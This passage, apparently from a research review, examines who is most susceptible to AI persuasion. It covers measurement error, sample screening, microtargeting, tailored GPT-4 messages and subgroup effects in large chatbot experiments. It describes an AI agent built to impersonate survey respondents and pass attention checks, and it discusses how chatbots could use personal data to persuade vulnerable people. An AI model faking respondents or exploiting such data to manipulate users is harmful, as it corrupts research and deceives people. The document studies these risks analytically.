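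The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If the rest is random noise unrelated to persuasion, the apparent difference in effect between people one standard deviation apart shrinks by the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.5, a real difference of 5 points looks like 3.5, and detecting it takes twice as many people as with a perfect measure. Averaging four equally good questions would raise the reliability to 0.8, and the sample would then have to be only 25% larger than with a perfect measure. Splitting a continuous score into "high" and "low" halves also loses information, which raises the required sample by more than half if the effect rises steadily with a normally distributed trait.

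Misclassifying participants weakens subgroup findings most when the subgroup is rare. For example, say 5% of people are isolated and move 20 points further than everyone else. If a questionnaire correctly identifies 80% of them but also labels 10% of the others as isolated, fewer than a third of the people it labels isolated really are, and the measured difference shrinks from 20 points to 5.7. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 3,300 people, compared with 660 if the questionnaire made no errors.

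Another weakness of self-rated knowledge is that people need to know something about a subject to judge how much they know. If people who know little rate themselves as well informed, the "high knowledge" group will include some of the people it is meant to be compared with. A short factual quiz before the conversation would avoid this, although quiz scores also contain random error.

These errors make a trait look less important than it is. They also bias comparisons between traits in favor of age and gender, which are measured more accurately than loneliness or trust. An experiment that finds no link between loneliness and persuasion may have missed one because it measured loneliness badly.

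### Who never takes part

Most of these experiments recruit adults who have signed up to answer surveys for money, which leaves out minors and people who are not online. It probably also leaves out many people in crisis, because they are less likely to take surveys and ethics committees would be reluctant to expose them to manipulation. All three groups matter for working out who is most vulnerable, and chatbots already have users who are minors or in crisis.

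A study's own rules exclude more people. Costello and colleagues recruited American adults through Cint, a marketplace that supplies respondents from many survey companies. They accepted only people using a desktop or laptop, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone. Participants had to pass attention and bot checks. They then described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model judged whether the description showed real uncertainty. Anyone who failed got one more attempt. Finally, the researchers kept only people who rated their belief strictly between 25 and 75 out of 100.

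The mean age was about 59 in the first two experiments and between 46 and 48 in the others. Across the samples, 74% to 88% of participants were white. The consent form warned everyone that some of the information might be inaccurate, but someone who meets a manipulative chatbot in ordinary life would not get that warning.

These rules suit the question that Costello and colleagues asked. Committed believers differ from committed sceptics in many ways, so if the AI promoted a theory to one group and disputed it with the other, any difference in effect could come from the people rather than the direction of the argument. Because the screening came before random assignment, it doesn't bias the comparison among those who remained. The researchers also report that other screening thresholds leave the main estimates almost unchanged. But nobody can estimate the effect on people who were screened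 out before they spoke to the AI. The experiments therefore show how far the AI moves undecided, attentive, mostly middle-aged people at a computer, but not how it affects firm believers or distracted people on their phones.

Screening also makes rare groups rarer. If distress makes people twice as likely to fail an attention check or give up, a group that was 5% of the recruits may be only 2.5% of the sample. The number of participants needed to detect a 5-point difference, by the formula above, then rises from 10,600 to about 20,600. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting in two stages, with a broad first survey and then a main study open only to people who gave high-quality answers. That should reduce noise, but if people who answer carefully also weigh arguments carefully, it would also select people who are harder to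 mislead.

Dropping the checks would be worse, because careless answers distort the results for small groups most. Suppose 1% of people belong to a rare group, everyone who pays attention moves 10 points, and 5% of participants click at random without reading. Half of the random clickers, 2.5% of the sample, will say they belong to the rare group, outnumbering its real members by more than two to one. The group will appear to move less than 3 points and everyone else nearly 10, so the group will look unusually resistant even though its real members react like everyone else.

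*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing bogus respondents afterwards generally improves the data, but that no single method does so reliably. Some impostors target rare groups because studies pay members to take part. Bayliff and colleagues (2026), in *Who is really participating?*, discuss people who exploit the payments offered in research on young people in mental health crises. Deliberate recruitment is the cheapest way to study a rare group according to the formula, but it also gives people the strongest reason to pretend they belong to it.

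### Answers written by AI

Software can now also fill in surveys convincingly. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that gives OpenAI's o4-mini language model an invented identity, including age, education, income and home state. The program reads each survey page, sends the model the question and its earlier answers, and types the reply key by key, with plausible spelling mistakes. It made ten errors in 6,000 attention checks, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined most tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for a person, such as writing code in an old programming language.

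Such respondents could distort a subgroup finding in two ways that ordinary bots could not. First, their answers fit the persona they are given. Westwood's program named 30% of American state capitals correctly when playing someone who had not finished high school and 95.5% when playing someone with a postgraduate degree. A program playing an uninformed person might also follow a stereotype of how easily such people change their minds, and so create a false subgroup difference. Second, they can identify what a study is about. When Westwood repeated a well-known experiment on support for military strikes, the program correctly identified the experiment's purpose in 85% of trials in one condition and 96% in the other.

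Westwood did not test conversations with a persuasive AI, so we can only infer how such a program would respond to one. If 2% of a sample were programs whose answers moved 40 points in the direction the researcher wanted after a persuasive conversation but did not move after small talk, the data would look like a small, highly susceptible tail. Subtracting the control group's large changes would not remove this false tail. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that answers shaped by language models can also reduce the number of extreme attitudes in the data, which would hide a real tail.

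Researchers still dispute how often this happens. A team led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific tested 5,200 respondents from ten survey platforms in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). Its software flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, and 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of language models. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool. In *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders cannot check the results because the company has not shared the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, depending on the platform,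 compared with 2.4% of people whom the researchers tested in person. The two studies' results could differ because of their tests or the platforms they chose. Some participants who failed may also have been people who asked a chatbot for help.

The most direct evidence about such help comes from participants' own chat histories. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared 712,930 survey submissions from workers on one platform with ChatGPT records that the workers had donated. Workers had used ChatGPT for about 1% of the submissions, and this share did not detectably rise over more than three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. People who donate their chat histories may have less to hide than others. Half of the assisted submissions involved fixed answer options, which the platform's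 detector does not cover.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (*Reply to Westwood*, 2026) argue that passing a survey's checks is much easier than maintaining a fake account on a platform that tracks its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), researchers who had suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets conceded that the signs they had relied on were not good enough.

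On the present evidence, careless and dishonest people damage survey data more than AI does. Gordon's team found that companies that run their own panels supplied the best human answers and marketplaces the worst, and that this difference was several times larger than the effect of AI. That counts in favour of experiments on Prolific, such as Hackenburg and colleagues', and helps to explain why Costello and colleagues, who also disabled pasting in the chat window, screened so heavily on Cint. But a contamination rate of 1% matters much more in a study of a 1% tail than in a study of the average.

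### When convenience samples are good enough

Researchers who rely on paid volunteers can point to evidence against these worries. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 survey experiments on American samples, mostly from a panel that recruits people at random by phone or post, with repeats of the same experiments on Mechanical Turk. They estimated effects for 16 subgroups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The original and repeat estimates differed significantly from each other in 59 of 393 comparisons, but the two were never both significantly different from zero in opposite directions. The paper gives a total of 101,745 survey responses, but the analyses used 69,599 observations, according to *Errata on Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)*, a 2026 list of corrections that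 leaves every estimate unchanged.

Subgroup effects matched across the 27 pairs largely because the average effects did. A message that worked well on one sample worked well on the other, for nearly every group. But within a single experiment, the subgroups with the largest effects in the national sample were mostly not the ones with the largest effects on Mechanical Turk. Coppock and colleagues conclude that effects hardly varied between subgroups, so it made little difference who took part. They add that published claims about moderators deserve more suspicion.

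This is good evidence that convenience samples are adequate for short survey messages and broad demographic groups, and a reason to expect small differences between, say, men and women in AI persuasion. But the experiments averaged only about 1,300 observations each. By the formula above, an experiment of that size with σ = 20 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two halves of the sample only if the difference is at least 6 points. Coppock and colleagues reply that a difference which takes a huge sample to find cannot be large, which is right for groups that make up a third or half of the sample. For a group of 1%, however, the same experiment would include about 13 members and could reliably detect only a difference of more than 30 points.

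The reply also fails for traits the researchers did not compare. None of the 16 subgroups is defined by loneliness, distress, trust in AI or knowledge of the issue, and a group can be average in age and education but differ from the average in all of these. Coppock and colleagues caution that their measures were coarse, that some subgroups were small and that they held the treatment constant. Unlike a fixed survey message, a chatbot can change its arguments in response to each person, which could make effects vary more.

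Selection within a subgroup can also bias results. A panel can contain the right number of older people and still give the wrong effect for them, because a 75-year-old who answers surveys on a laptop every week may have little in common with one who has just started using a chatbot. Weighting the sample to match the population's ages would not correct this. Weights also cannot make up for people who are entirely absent, and researchers cannot learn how a chatbot affects a 15-year-old by comparing two samples of adults.

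## Earlier persuasion research and tests of tailored messages

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix's comparison of 27 survey experiments is part of a larger body of research in which political messages changed the opinions of very different kinds of people by similar amounts. This research is the best reason to doubt that a message with a modest average effect has much larger effects on some people.

### Persuasion in parallel

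*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) argues that, in general, groups that disagree about a policy respond to the same information in the same direction and by about the same amount, so their opinions move in parallel and the gap between them remains. According to the main rival theory, motivated reasoning, people twist unwelcome evidence to suit what they already believe. Many versions of this theory predict backlash, in which an argument for a policy makes its opponents more opposed.

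A 2021 draft of the book covers 23 survey experiments on subjects such as gun control, free trade and drone strikes. In it, Coppock separates a strong form of the thesis from a weak one. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock admits that this is false, because some of the experiments found significant differences between groups, but thinks these differences rarely matter politically. The weak form is that no group moves away from the argument, and none of the experiments found a group that did. The effects are usually small, around 5 percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

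The evidence is much better for the weak form, as one experiment shows. Participants either read a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax or read nothing, then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 people on Mechanical Turk, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points and Democrats 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it moved Republicans 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29. Both parties moved towards Paul's position in both samples, with no sign of backlash. But Republicans on Mechanical Turk moved about twice as far as Democrats, and based on the published standard errors, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty.

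In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, 2023), a discussion of the book, the political scientist John Sides asked whether persuasion is still parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Coppock answered that equal changes in people's underlying opinions can look unequal on a survey scale. That is true, for the reasons Ding and colleagues gave, but a survey scale can also make unequal changes look equal.

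Coppock excludes group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. Telling people that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both backlash and parallel persuasion from experiments on public-health appeals during the Covid-19 pandemic. Several of the book's critics pointed out that most real political messages contain group cues. A chatbot can also use them in its arguments, and can choose the endorsement that suits the person it is talking to.

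### Fifty-nine experiments on campaign advertisements

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for hidden differences in advertisements' effects by testing 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 nearly identical experiments. In each of 29 weeks between March and November of that year, the survey company YouGov supplied a new sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, about 34,000 people in all. The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked them to rate the candidates on a five-point scale and say how they would vote.

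On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on ratings differed by less than 0.04 points among Republicans, Democrats and independents, well within the margin of error. Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans did not respond more to advertisements for their own side.

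Coppock, Hill and Vavreck also estimated how much the true effects varied after allowing for sampling error. The average effect on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across experiments. When they split each experiment into six groups, by party and by whether people lived in a closely contested state, the standard deviation was 0.15. An effect two standard deviations above the average would then be about 0.35 points, or 9% of the scale's range. They call this small, and it is in absolute terms, but it is seven times the average effect. A formal test also clearly rejected the hypothesis that all the groups reacted alike (p = 0.0002). For vote intentions, the standard deviation was 2 percentage points and the same test was inconclusive (p = 0.096). The published paper mistakenly gives this p-value as 0.96, which *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects.

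Both standard deviations describe averages of whole experiments or of large groups within them. They would not reveal a small group of strongly affected people spread evenly across parties and states, such as one viewer in twenty who moved a full point while nobody else moved. The paper's conclusion that effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person" therefore goes further than its data, which compare groups. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure personality, interest in politics or need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking things through), because they spent their budget on many short surveys instead of fewer long ones. Jamie Druckman, another of the book's critics, made a similar complaint about the 23 experiments, which leave out differences in people's ability and motivation to weigh an argument, the two most important factors in the elaboration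 likelihood model.

If nobody moves backwards, a small average effect limits how many people can have moved far. With an average of 0.05 points, at most 5% of viewers can have moved a full point, a quarter of the scale, because a larger share would push the average above 0.05. AI conversations can have larger average effects, which makes this limit looser. With an average effect of 10 points on a 0–100 scale, as many as 40% of people could have moved a quarter of the scale.

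There are other reasons a conversation may not work like an advertisement. The experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands, so most viewers had probably heard the arguments before. Everyone in a treatment group also watched the same video, whereas someone who asks a chatbot more questions will get more arguments.

### What tailoring can reveal

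Tests of personalisation are an indirect way to look for differences between people. If measurable characteristics strongly predict which argument works on whom, giving each person the argument that suits them should persuade much more than giving everyone the same one.

Suppose that argument m moves people with characteristics x by

τₘ(x) = aₘ + s(x) + gₘ(x),

where aₘ is the general strength of the argument, s(x) is how easily any argument moves such people, and gₘ(x) is how well this particular argument suits them. A perfectly informed persuader who tailors the argument gains

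E[maxₘ τₘ(X)] − maxₘ E[τₘ(X)]

over one who gives everybody the best single argument. The term s(x) is the same for every argument, so it cancels out. The gain depends only on how the arguments differ in strength and fit.

For example, suppose an argument about cost moves younger people 12 points and older people 4, while an argument about fairness moves younger people 4 points and older people 12. If half the audience is young, either argument alone moves people 8 points on average, and matching the argument to age raises this to 12. Suppose instead that the cost argument moves a tenth of people 50 points and everyone else 2, while the fairness argument moves the same tenth 45 points and everyone else 1. Tailoring then gains nothing because the cost argument works better for everyone, even though it moves some people 25 times as far as others.

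Tests of tailoring can show whether different people need different arguments, but not whether some people are easily persuaded by any argument. If tailored messages do no better than untailored ones, the same argument may be best for everyone, or the persuader may have guessed wrongly about which argument suits whom.

### Matching people to existing advertisements

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues used people's actual reactions, rather than guesswork, to match messages to people. Microtargeting means choosing political messages for people based on detailed personal data. According to the MIT News article *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information or one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal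 basic income. They trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. They then assigned over 5,000 other people to a control group, a random advertisement, the advertisement that had done best overall, or the one the model predicted would work best on them.

Choosing which advertisement to show people by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using up to four characteristics added nothing. The benefit differed considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. This result counts against a strict reading of the parallel thesis, because targeting could not help if every advertisement had the same effect on every group. But the gain is small in absolute terms when the original effect is small.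 If the best advertisement moved people 2 points, the right one for each group would move them 3.4.

The best single advertisement is a demanding but realistic standard, because campaigns already test advertisements before airing them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analyse an archive in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 respondents.

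Targeting is more likely to outperform a randomly chosen advertisement than the best single one. In *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021), a working paper on the 2020 American election, a model chose one of five anti-Biden advertisements for each participant in the targeted group, while the control group saw one at random. Among unaligned respondents who had not yet voted, targeting reduced the share intending to vote for Biden by 7.1 percentage points and raised the share opposed to him by 8.7, according to Harukawa's slides, *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*. Some of this gain may have come from avoiding weak advertisements, which a campaign could do without knowing anything about the viewer. The figures also apply only to a subgroup, and large subgroup estimates are more likely to be exaggerated.

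### Messages written to order

A language model can write a new message for each person instead of choosing one from a list. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, an experiment with 8,587 participants. Their software inserted people's answers about themselves into instructions for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which wrote each person a message on one of four issues. Some participants received a message written for someone with their characteristics, some received one written for someone with the wrong characteristics, and some received the most persuasive general message GPT-4 could write.

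| Message | Average effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| General | 6.20 |
| Tailored to the person's own characteristics | 4.83 |
| Tailored to the wrong characteristics | 3.12 |

The difference between the general and the correctly tailored messages could have been due to chance. Each extra personal characteristic given to GPT-4 added 0.13 points, which could also have been due to chance.

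Comparing correctly and incorrectly tailored messages is the better test of whether people differ in what persuades them, because GPT-4 wrote both for a particular kind of person. Across all four issues, the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). On support for NATO, however, correctly tailored messages moved opinion 5.6 points and incorrectly tailored ones 1.0, a significant difference. The general message moved opinion on NATO the most, by 8.4 points. On that issue, matching the message to the reader helped, but not enough to offset the loss from writing for a particular kind of person.

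Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what demographic groups believe, or reduced each group to a stereotype that its members found off-putting. The strongest case for a policy may also depend little on who is reading it. Of the six characteristics by which they compared participants, only age made a significant difference, with tailored messages working better on people aged 46 or older. Six tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that older people are more susceptible to tailored messages.

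The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that simple demographic facts were the wrong data and that rich psychological profiles would work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that real campaigns have and use demographic data, and that several of the studies their critics cited did not directly measure changes in attitude. They agreed that richer data might succeed where theirs failed.

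*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found in four experiments that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the style matched their personality. The researchers calculate that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would lift about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 above the midpoint of the rating scale. But a message in a familiar style could be rated as more persuasive without changing more minds. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found in three further studies that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-tailored advertisements.

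In studies that measured attitudes, general messages have compared well with tailored ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared four approaches in two preregistered experiments, one of them on immigration. AI persuasion mostly shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and they found no evidence that customised messages did better than a single general one.

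### Personal data in conversations

The best-known positive result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 900 people debated GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, each arguing a randomly assigned side. In half the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%) compared with a human without it. GPT-4 without the information raised the odds by 22%, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters were no more persuasive with the information than without it.

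The headline figure of 81% combines the advantage of an AI over a person with the advantage of personal data. Only the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of the data. The estimates imply that the data raised the odds by about 49%, with a p-value of 0.04. Each version had 150 debates, enough for 80% power only if the true difference is at least about a third of a standard deviation. If the real benefit is smaller, the estimate is probably exaggerated. It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the data, since Salvi and colleagues found that its tailored and untailored arguments were very similar in the language features they measured.

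A far larger test suggests a much smaller benefit from personalization. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. The simplest gave the model a person's initial rating and their explanation of it. The second trained models on past conversations along with these answers and nine facts such as age and party. The third used the same information to train a separate model to choose, from several possible replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Together the three methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 point in any experiment.

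This result gives a rough estimate of how much the right argument depends on the person. Suppose an AI always picks the better of two arguments for each person, the arguments are equally strong on average, and the difference between their predicted effects is normally distributed across people. The gain from tailoring is then 0.4 times the standard deviation of that difference, so a gain of 0.43 points implies a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. The true figure could be much larger if the models used the data badly.

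### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared tailoring with different things. Tailoring looks most effective when compared with a random advertisement or a human opponent, and least effective when compared with the best general message the same AI can write. The small debate experiment and the very large study of conversations may not conflict, because the debate experiment's estimate is very imprecise.

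Tappin's team found a clear benefit from tailoring against a demanding comparison, most likely because their model had learned from thousands of people's reactions. GPT-4 had to rely on general ideas about what, for example, a middle-aged Republican would find convincing. But learning from reactions isn't enough, since two of the three methods in the levers study also learned from earlier conversations and gained little.

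Those conversations also differed from advertisements because even the chatbot without personal data learned participants' views as they talked and could then answer their objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added benefit of having information about someone in advance, beyond whatever the AI gains from the conversation. A video cannot adjust to a viewer's responses, so advance information may be more useful to an advertiser than to a chatbot.

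None of these experiments gave the AI anything like the months of earlier conversations that everyday chatbots often draw on. Those conversations might reveal an illness, a debt or a recent bereavement, any of which could matter more than age or party. Such details would matter for only a few people on any given subject, so even a large benefit could barely change the average. If personalisation added 21 points for 2% of people and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be about 0.4 points, the same as in the levers study.

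## Planned subgroup comparisons in large political experiments

Researchers can look for people who are easy to persuade with any argument by checking whether the same AI moves one group further than another within a single experiment. Tests of tailored messages cannot identify such people. In the large political experiments that allow this comparison, people's starting position was often related to how far they moved, while most other characteristics made no difference distinguishable from chance. But the starting position also limits how much movement a survey can record, and which group looks most susceptible depends on which outcome is measured.

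### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues planned an unusually broad subgroup comparison for their experiments on AI and expert persuaders, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals. Compared with a control chat, members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. Debaters who had studied and practised against the AI shifted them by 9.7 points, 4.1 less than the AI. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. In the fourth experiment, on charitable giving, the AI raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers recontacted people from the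 opinion experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The researchers specified in advance 14 ways of splitting participants by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 overlapping groups. In 45 of these groups, the AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders, by between 3.3 and 9.0 points. The groups may still have reacted differently, because each test only compared the AI's lead in that group with zero. But chance could explain much of the range. If the true lead were 6 points in every group, each group were a quarter of the sample, and answers had a standard deviation of 20, chance alone would spread the 49 estimates from roughly 4 points to roughly 8.

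When the researchers tested the differences directly and corrected for running 14 tests, only two moderators remained statistically significant. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy, and 3.7 points among people at the 75th. It was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more.

All of these figures measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its effect compared with the control group, which the main article does not break down by these characteristics. The lead can differ between groups even when the AI's effect does not. Suppose the AI moves everyone 14 points, while human persuaders move less informed people 7 points and better informed people 8.6. The leads are then the published 7.0 and 5.4, and they differ only because human persuaders do worse with less informed people. If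 instead the AI always moves people twice as far as a human does, its effect is twice its lead. It would then be 14.0 points among the less informed and 10.8 among the better informed. By initial agreement, it would be 17.4 points at the 25th percentile and 7.4 at the 75th.

The AI may plausibly have an extra advantage with people who know little because it makes so many factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the debaters, judging by the gain from their coaching, made about three before coaching and fewer than five after it. The kinds of persuader that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Someone new to an issue will find more of the AI's claims unfamiliar and be less able to answer them. Even so, a difference of 1.6 points on a 100-point scale is modest, and it doesn't suggest that the least informed people move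 several times as far as everyone else.

### Opponents and supporters

The levers study reports effects relative to a control group for at least one subgroup, people who initially disagreed with the position being argued. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for positions on 707 British political issues. The experiments involved 42,357 different people, some of whom are counted more than once in the usual figure of 76,977 participants. The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had effects of 15.9 and 26.1 points, respectively. If people who initially disagreed made up 40% of the sample, the 9.4-point average implies that everyone else moved about 5.5 points.

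The researchers also collected much of the data needed to test for other moderators. In the second and third experiments they recorded people's political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and sense of the issue's importance, so that the models could use the answers to personalise their arguments. The supplement has 170 tables, but its sections cover models, training methods, personalisation, instructions, accuracy and dropout, and none covers whether knowledge or trust predicted a larger effect.

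Hackenburg and colleagues found that opponents moved over 60% further than the average participant. In the same experiments, personalisation had only a small benefit, which they take as support for theories in which people respond to messages in similar ways. But that benefit reflects only whether different arguments suit different people, not how far people move.

A study like this one cannot show that opponents are always the easiest people to persuade, because the AI argues against the views of some participants and agrees with others, who may have heard its arguments already. Velez and colleagues instead had the AI argue against each person's own view in the single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of their field experiment. Supporters of a universal basic income moved 0.42 standard deviations against it, while opponents moved 0.22 in its favour. This exploratory comparison suggests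 that the side the AI takes can matter as much as whether the person starts out opposed.

### Ceiling effects

Part of the difference between opponents and supporters is a ceiling effect, because people already near the top of the scale have little room to rise. Suppose an AI would add 14 points to anyone's agreement and a human persuader would add 7. Someone who starts at 50 ends at 64 after talking to the AI and at 57 after talking to the human. Someone who starts at 90 ends at 100, the maximum, after talking to the AI and at 97 after talking to the human. The AI appears to move the second person 4 points less than the first, although the arguments were equally convincing to both.

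A ceiling shrinks the AI's lead over the human proportionally more than it shrinks the AI's effect, because the stronger persuader reaches the ceiling first. In this example, the AI's effect falls from 14 points to 10, a drop of 29%, while its lead falls from 7 points to 3, a drop of 57%. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a ceiling may partly explain why the AI's lead was smaller among people who already agreed with a policy.

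The American election experiment of Lin and colleagues shows a much more obvious ceiling. Chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in conversations with 2,306 people, who rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100. At least half of each candidate's supporters had answered 100 before the conversation. The table compares people whose chatbot favoured their own candidate with people whose chatbot favoured the opponent.

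| Supporters of | Started below 100 | Started at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | +4.0 points | +0.8 points |
| Harris | +5.2 points | +0.5 points |

Lin and colleagues chose this split after seeing the data. Their preregistered test for Trump supporters, which used the full range of initial answers, also found a smaller effect among people who were more likely to vote (p = 0.025). The equivalent test for Harris supporters, labeled exploratory in the supplement's tables, was inconclusive (p = 0.095).

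People who start at 100 cannot go higher, but some give a slightly lower answer the second time. They can show a positive effect only because the experiment compares two chatbots, and their answers fell less after hearing the case for their own candidate than after talking to the other chatbot.

The ceiling on voting is partly real, because a chatbot cannot make someone who is certain to vote more likely to do so. But a person who rates a policy 100 out of 100 can still become more attached to it, more willing to give money to it or harder to persuade otherwise, and the survey would not measure these changes. Subgroup results on opinion scales can therefore miss persuasion among people who already agree.

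### The Massachusetts ballot

Experimenters can avoid ceiling effects by arguing against people's existing views, so that everyone has room to change their position. Lin and colleagues did this with people who had strong views on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. The comparison depended on each person's initial position, and the researchers preregistered all three analyses.

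| Initial position | People | What the analysis compares | Difference in support (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 99 | AI arguing for the measure, against a control group | +14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Not extreme | 193 | AI arguing for it, against AI arguing against it | +22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strongly in favour | 209 | AI arguing against the measure, against a control group | −5.6 points (−8.9 to −2.3) |

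People without extreme views appear to have moved the furthest, but their figure adds the sizes of two shifts in opposite directions, one caused by each of two AIs. If the shifts were equal, each was about 11 points, which is between the other two results.

Strong opponents moved more than twice as far as strong supporters. The difference was 9.3 points, with a standard error of 4.7 based on the published standard errors, so a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The evidence for a difference is stronger on a second question, about people's general attitude to legalising psychedelics. Opponents moved 17.2 points on that question and supporters moved 5.1, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred.

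Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that opponents are more persuadable, because the two groups heard opposite arguments. The case for legalisation may be stronger than the case against it, or less familiar to the people who hadn't accepted it. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, supporters moved further than opponents, so the case against the policy may have been the stronger or less familiar one. Lin and colleagues' middle group heard both cases and could have helped to settle the question for Massachusetts, but the published model compares the two AIs without a control group, so it doesn't show how far each one moved people.

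### Two chatbots pulling apart

The main results of the three election experiments are also hard to interpret, because each combines the effects of two opposed AIs. Participants rated their preference between two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them. Afterwards, the gap between people who had talked to chatbots supporting different candidates was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. (The Canadian and Polish figures come from chatbots that were free to use facts.) If both AIs were equally persuasive, a gap of 10 points means that each moved people about 5, well below the 13.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured against a control group for policy issues.

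Lin and colleagues used preregistered models to test whether the gap depended on which candidate people preferred at the start. In the United States, the gap was 0.8 points wider for each standard deviation increase in initial preference for Trump (p = 0.038). The differences in Canada and Poland were not statistically significant (p = 0.41 and p = 0.23).

These last two results are compatible with a large role for initial preference. Suppose supporters of Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate in Canada, move 2 points further towards him after talking to a chatbot on his side, and 8 points away from him after talking to one that favours his rival, Pierre Poilievre. Suppose Poilievre's supporters do the reverse. The gap between the two chatbots is then 10 points in both groups, so the analysis would show no moderation by initial preference, even though each chatbot moved its candidate's opponents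 four times as far as his supporters. Comparing opposed AIs helps detect persuasion because the difference is twice the average effect of one chatbot. For subgroups, however, it measures only how far people move in both directions combined.

### Moving people towards the middle

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025), an economist at the German research institute ZEW, tested whether AI could move people on both sides of an issue toward the middle. Walter asked 811 Americans how much support the United States should give Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 7. Anyone who chose the midpoint, 4, was excluded. GPT-4o then tried to persuade the treatment group to choose 4, which stood for keeping support at its current level. In the control group, the same model discussed Ukraine but was instructed to make people feel confident in their existing opinion. The treatment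 reduced people's distance from the midpoint by 0.39 points more than the control conversation did. Part of that difference could have come from the control chatbot, if it discouraged people from changing their minds.

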